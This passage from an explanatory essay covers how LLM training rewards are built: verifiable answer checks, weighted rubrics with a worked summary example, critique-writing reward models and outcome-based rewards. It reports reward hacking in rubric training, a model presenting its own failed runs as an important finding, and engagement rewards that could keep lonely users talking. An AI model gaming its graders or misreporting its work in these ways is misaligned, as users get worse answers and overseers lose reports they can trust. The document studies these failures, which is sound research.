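where R is the solution's reward, and made solutions with positive advantages more likely. If 4 of 16 solutions are correct and correctness is the only reward, each correct one gets an advantage of 1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. If all 16 are correct, or all 16 are wrong, the rewards don't differ and the model learns nothing from the problem. This is an extreme case of the low variance that Razin and colleagues found to slow training.

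R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, rose from 15.6% to 71.0%. DeepSeek avoided a learned reward model for R1-Zero because it had found that large-scale training could exploit one. A rule that compares final answers gives no reward for repeating "the" many times, so it removes most of the accidental high scores that worried Karpathy. But the rule checks only the answer, and R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read and mixed several languages. For the released model, DeepSeek added examples of readable reasoning, a reward for keeping to one language, and learned reward models for general requests.

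Models have since solved problems much harder than those in school competitions. OpenAI released one such model in 2026, and its announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, reports a score of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a benchmark of very difficult mathematics problems. The model has also helped solve long-standing open problems. OpenAI credits pretraining, reinforcement learning and alignment work together, so these results don't show how much verifiable rewards contributed.

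A check needs a standard that people have agreed on beforehand. Mathematicians will accept the same final answer, but readers may want different things from a summary, so success in mathematics doesn't show that checks will work for open-ended tasks. Even in mathematics, a correct answer can rest on poor reasoning. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of written grading criteria, describes attempts to penalise unsound steps that a check of the final answer would miss. In programming, maintainers in METR's study rejected many changes that had passed their tests.

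Ability at checkable problems may not carry over to requests that need interpretation. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complained that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but has great difficulty working out what the user wanted. This is one writer's reading of early feedback, not a measurement.

### Rubrics written for each prompt

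A rubric splits the question of whether an answer is good into several smaller ones. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had a language model write between 7 and 20 criteria for each prompt, usually with a reference answer to work from. It labelled each criterion essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. During training, an LLM judge decides which criteria an answer meets, and the reward is

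r = (total weight of the criteria met) / (total weight of all criteria)

The researchers set the weights by hand at 1.0 for essential criteria, 0.7 for important ones, 0.3 for optional ones and 0.9 for pitfalls. An answer earns a pitfall's weight by avoiding the mistake. A verifiable reward is the special case in which there is only one criterion and a program can check it.

They also tried giving the judge the whole rubric and asking for one overall mark out of ten. This did better than the fixed formula, which they describe as easier to interpret but potentially brittle. In one experiment, they trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on about 3,500 medical conversations and tested it on 1,000 others from HealthBench, a benchmark with criteria written by doctors. The rubric versions in the table all use the overall mark.

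| Reward during training | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Judge's mark, with no guidance | 23.9% |
| Judge's mark, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Judge's mark, with a rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Judge's mark, with a human-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Judge's mark, with a rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Of the 12 points between the worst and best rewards, 7.8 come from showing the judge a reference answer and 4.2 from turning that answer into a rubric. Much of the benefit therefore comes from giving the judge expert information, whatever its form. The test somewhat favours rubrics because it grades answers the same way the training does. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the best rubric method improved on the unguided mark by up to 7% in relative terms. One generic rubric for every prompt worked less well because it didn't cover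 what each question required.

### Turning "summarise this article" into a rubric

Suppose an article reports that a town council will close its swimming pool in September because repairs would cost £3 million. It adds that the local school has nowhere else to teach swimming. Here are two summaries:

- Summary A: "The council will close the pool in September because repairs would cost £3 million. The school will have nowhere to teach swimming, and 12 staff will lose their jobs."
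- Summary B: "The council will close the pool in September because repairs would cost £3 million."

The article says nothing about job losses. The table scores the summaries on five criteria, using the weights from *Rubrics as Rewards*.

| Criterion | Weight | Summary A | Summary B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says the council will close the pool in September | 1.0 | Met | Met |
| Gives the cost of repairs as the reason | 0.7 | Met | Met |
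| Mentions the school's swimming lessons | 0.7 | Met | Not met |
| Avoids claims the article doesn't support | 0.9 | Not met | Met |
| Is clear and under 40 words | 0.3 | Met | Met |
| Score | 3.6 in total | 2.7 / 3.6 = 0.75 | 2.9 / 3.6 = 0.81 |

B wins because avoiding an invented claim carries more weight than mentioning the lessons. With equal weights, each summary would score 0.8. An editor choosing a summary for the school's newsletter might consider the lessons essential and raise their weight to 1.0. A would then win by 0.77 to 0.74, even though none of the judge's verdicts changed. An editor who refuses to print unsupported claims could instead give A a score of zero, as Cognition does with code that fails a blocker.

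The article doesn't determine which of these scores is right. The weights record what someone thinks a reader needs, which is the same judgement a labeller makes when choosing between the summaries. The rubric makes that judgement visible, so an editor who disagrees can change a number instead of collecting thousands of new comparisons. Applying the criteria also takes judgement, since the judge must still decide whether a summary is clear. Asking for one overall mark hides the weights again, although the judge can still refer to the criteria.

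### How training exploits a rubric

A policy can gain reward from an LLM judge's mistakes or from gaps in the rubric. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) separated these two problems. They trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on medical and scientific questions, with either GPT-4o mini or the stronger GPT-OSS-120B as the judge. They then checked the results with a panel of models not used in training: GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6.

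On medical answers from the untrained policy, GPT-4o mini agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of criteria and wrongly accepted about 10%. To see how training changed these errors, the researchers took the criteria that the judge accepted at one point in training but had rejected 25 steps earlier, and measured what share of them, by weight, all three panel members rejected.

| Judge used in training | Medicine | Science |
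|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | Rose from 39% to 65% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 15% to 21%, no upward trend | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

Some of the rise could occur without exploitation, because a policy may meet the easier criteria first and only later meet the harder ones, where the judge makes more mistakes. But when the medical policy was trained with the weaker judge, GPT-4o mini, its HealthBench score also peaked at step 200 and had lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. With the stronger judge, the score kept rising. This is evidence that the policy trained with GPT-4o mini did get worse.

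Both judges mistakenly accepted answers that met only half of a two-part criterion, implied a required point without stating it, or were only roughly on the right topic. In the pool example, a judge might accept "the closure will affect local children" as a mention of the school's swimming lessons. Single-point criteria with exact wording should reduce these errors, though the researchers didn't test this.

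A stronger judge didn't fix the gaps in the rubrics. After training with it, strong judges using the rubric preferred the trained policy's answers, while judges without the rubric preferred the untrained policy's. The trained policy's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant. Mahmoud and colleagues connect this to criteria that reward the presence of particular content. All the criteria in their data had positive weights. Suppose an extra sentence has a 20% chance of meeting another criterion and a 10% chance of being false. If no criterion covers false statements, adding the sentence raises the expected reward. Summary A, for instance, would score a perfect 1 if the pool rubric lacked its fourth criterion.

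The judges without a rubric were also language models, and they may have been wrong about which answers were better. The panel's agreement with human graders on individual criteria was within the usual range of agreement between people, but this doesn't measure its overall preferences.

Rubric training can also stop raising the rubric score itself. *Autorubric* (2026) describes training a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on instructions that each had about seven expert-written criteria. The model's average training score rose from 0.774 in the first pass through the data to 0.825 in the third, then fell over the next two. Overoptimisation in the usual sense can't explain that decline, because it would have raised the training score.

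### Reward models that write a critique first

A critique-writing reward model, often called a generative reward model, describes the strengths and weaknesses of the answers before giving its verdict, while an ordinary reward model gives only a score. Developers hope that writing the critique will make the model examine the answers properly, and people can check the critique. Developers usually train such a model by reinforcement learning, with a reward of 1 if it picks the answer that people preferred and 0 otherwise.

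Rewarding correct verdicts on pairs resembles a verifiable reward, but a guess is right half the time because there are only two possible verdicts. Suppose a model can reliably judge 60% of pairs and guesses on the rest. It will be right on 80% of pairs, and a quarter of its correct verdicts will be lucky guesses. Training rewards the critiques that accompany those guesses as much as it rewards sound ones. If the model could instead reliably solve 60% of a set of mathematics problems and guessed among 1,000 equally plausible answers on the rest, lucky guesses would make up less than 0.1% of its correct answers.

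Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, measured how often models make the correct choice but give a flawed critique. They compared the models' critiques with ones people had written for the same pairs. The critique was flawed for 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices, 34% of Claude 3.7 Sonnet's, and 44% of those from a 7-billion-parameter model built to judge answers. On mathematics problems, correct answers with invalid reasoning were very rare.

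In one example, two answers explain the causes of the French Revolution. The reward model picks the better one, but its written explanation is that both are factually correct and the winner is better structured. The human reviewer picks the same answer because the other contains historical errors. A reward model that judges by structure will pick the wrong answer when the inaccurate one is better organised.

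Wang and colleagues therefore gave an additional reward for a correct choice if the critique's main points matched those of a human critique. This produced more accurate reward models than training on choices alone. Few datasets contain human critiques, so they also trained a second network to predict the additional reward for examples without one.

Several ways of recognising a sound critique were tested on 49 hand-labelled examples. When GPT-5 mini simply judged whether a critique was correct, it was right 49% of the time. When it measured how closely the main points matched a human critique, it was right 86% of the time. The sample is small, but the difference suggests that the human critique supplied knowledge the model lacked.

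Similarity to a human critique is itself a proxy. A reward model gets no credit for finding an error the person missed. Rewarding a critique only for how many of the human points it covered tended to cause reward hacking. A critique that lists every possible complaint will cover most of those points. Matching the human reasons also doesn't prove that the model used them to reach its verdict.

### Rewards from what later happens to the user

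People often know more about an answer after they have acted on it. Someone who asked about pip may approve of a command when they read it and discover a week later that a colleague can't rebuild the project. A model developer can directly address this gap between human judgement and the true objective by waiting for later outcomes and using them as the reward. These might include whether the software kept working, whether a customer returned a product or whether a student passed a later test.

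In *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users*, Irvine, Boubert and colleagues (2023) at the chatbot company Chai Research trained a reward model on labels derived automatically from users' behaviour instead of on pairwise comparisons. They then used it to choose among possible replies. In trials on groups of 10,000 new daily users, this lengthened conversations by up to 70% and increased the share of users who came back by more than 30%.

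The choice of outcome determines what such a reward encourages. Long conversations may suit an entertainment app, but a person who wants a package installed would rather have a short one. A reward for conversation length would favour answers that leave the problem half solved or keep a lonely user talking. What users do may also differ from what they would endorse after thinking about it.

Later outcomes are slow to arrive and depend on much besides the answer. Suppose one answer solves 60% of users' problems and another 65%. A developer would need to give each answer to about 1,500 users to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference with the usual statistical test. Training compares far too many answers to test each one this way. Experimenting on users is also unacceptable for some questions, such as those about medicines.

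A reward can also come from simulated outcomes. In *RLHS* (2025), Liang, Hu and colleagues trained shopping assistants on feedback that a simulated customer gave after seeing how the purchase turned out. In a study with human participants, these assistants helped people reach their goals better than ones trained on immediate feedback. Larson's laughter reward also predicted a later reaction, but only one turn ahead. Simulated outcomes are quick and harmless, but the policy is then optimized for a model of the user, which can have its own gaps.

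### Two equal scores and a 17-point difference

Epoch AI, a research group that studies AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into a single index of models' capabilities. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on this index. GPT-6.2 Astra roughly matched that score later in November.

Epoch also graded the two models, and four others, on tasks from its own work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) reports that human graders gave GPT-6.2 Astra an average of 65%, 17 points below Fable 5.2. On every task, all six models fell short of the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

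Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe an earlier round in which Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra both averaged 65%, but Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of those pieces of work if an employee had submitted it. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the limit on answer length so low that 22% of runs returned no answer, then presented these failures as an important finding about the models it was testing. It would have received credit under a rubric that only required the report to contain a finding.

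The hand-graded comparison suggests that an automatic score can be a poor measure of usefulness. The two models' index scores gave no reason to prefer either one, but the people who needed the work done found a large difference between them. Benchmarks favour tasks that are easy to grade, and Hong and colleagues found that models did better on clearly defined tasks than on ones that called for judgement. But the comparison covers only one organisation's work, and the index may still accurately measure the abilities it tests, since two models with the same average across many benchmarks can have different strengths.

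Epoch's results are also a problem for LLM judges, because models preferred their own output to better human work. A developer who used such a model to decide whether AI work had reached a human standard could wrongly conclude that it had. The effect on training is harder to predict. GRPO compares a policy's answers only with each other, so an unearned bonus would cancel out if the judge gave it equally to all of them. The bonus does harm when it varies, because training then favours the answers that most resemble the judge's own writing.

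Mowshowitz thinks GPT-6.2 Astra is very good at producing what an AI grader will rate highly, whether or not it matches the user's intent. That would fit its weaker hand-graded result, but Epoch's comparison doesn't test this explanation. RAND, an American research organisation, warns that existing LLM judging methods are biased and disagree with experts, particularly in specialised fields, which also suggests caution about using LLM judges alone. Rubrics help somewhat. Gunjal and colleagues found that judges given a rubric were better at distinguishing answers that medical practitioners had approved from deliberately altered versions, and that small judges improved most. But spotting an alteration is probably easier for a judge than recognising that a person's work is better than its own.

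### Why developers still use preference scores

A learned preference score remains useful for tone, taste and clarity because how good an answer is in these respects depends largely on how people react to it. Readers can often tell which of two condolence messages is kinder even if they can't write criteria for kindness. A rubric might require the message to express sympathy, but a stock phrase would meet that requirement. A preference model can learn from thousands of choices that some expressions of sympathy work better than others. It can also score an answer without a new rubric for each prompt and without waiting for an outcome.

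Human reactions also matter to questions that look more factual. In *PrivacyAlign*, Tamber, Puri and colleagues (2026) argue that people's judgements partly define what counts as a breach of privacy, since the same disclosure can be fine in one setting and wrong in another. They collected 3,516 annotations from 599 people on 1,350 pairs of messages and other actions by AI assistants. Two annotators agreed on the better response 78% of the time.

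The reward can also come from an LLM judge that reads people's reasons during training. For each prompt, the judge sees two earlier responses and what annotators wrote about them. It then compares the policy's new responses in pairs, in both orders, on a scale from −2 to 2. Each response's reward is its average margin over the others. This can work better than training a reward model on the same annotations. The small models trained this way improved on PrivacyAlign and on existing privacy benchmarks, but people had to annotate each training prompt first.

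Current training usually combines several kinds of reward. *Nemotron-Cascade* (Wang, Lee and colleagues, 2025) describes how Nvidia trained models with 8 and 14 billion parameters in stages. After supervised fine-tuning, the models went through RLHF with a learned reward model, then separate reinforcement learning stages for instruction following, mathematics, competitive programming and software engineering. The reward for mathematics came from rule-based checks, and the reward for programming came from running the code.

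The table shows the 8-billion-parameter model's scores before and after all the reinforcement learning.

| Benchmark | After fine-tuning | After all stages |
|---|---|---|
| ArenaHard (open-ended requests) | 70.0 | 87.9 |
| IFEval (precise instructions) | 70.8 | 90.2 |
| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 72.8 | 80.1 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (programming) | 56.7 | 71.1 |

Nvidia found that RLHF made answers less wordy and improved reasoning, which suggests that preference scores can improve more than style. Later training stages rarely reduced scores from earlier ones. An alternative to training in stages is to mix different kinds of prompts in one run, each with its own reward. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* cites work in which combining verifiable rewards for closed problems with rubrics for open questions did better than using either alone.

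Combining two rewards for the same answer again raises the problem of how to weight them. Suppose a working program with a clumsy explanation gets 1 from its tests and 0.3 from a preference model, while a broken program with an appealing explanation gets 0 and 0.9. A simple average favours the working program, by 0.65 to 0.45. If the preference score counts for 70%, the broken program wins by 0.63 to 0.51. Multiplying the two scores avoids this, because a program that fails its tests then scores zero.
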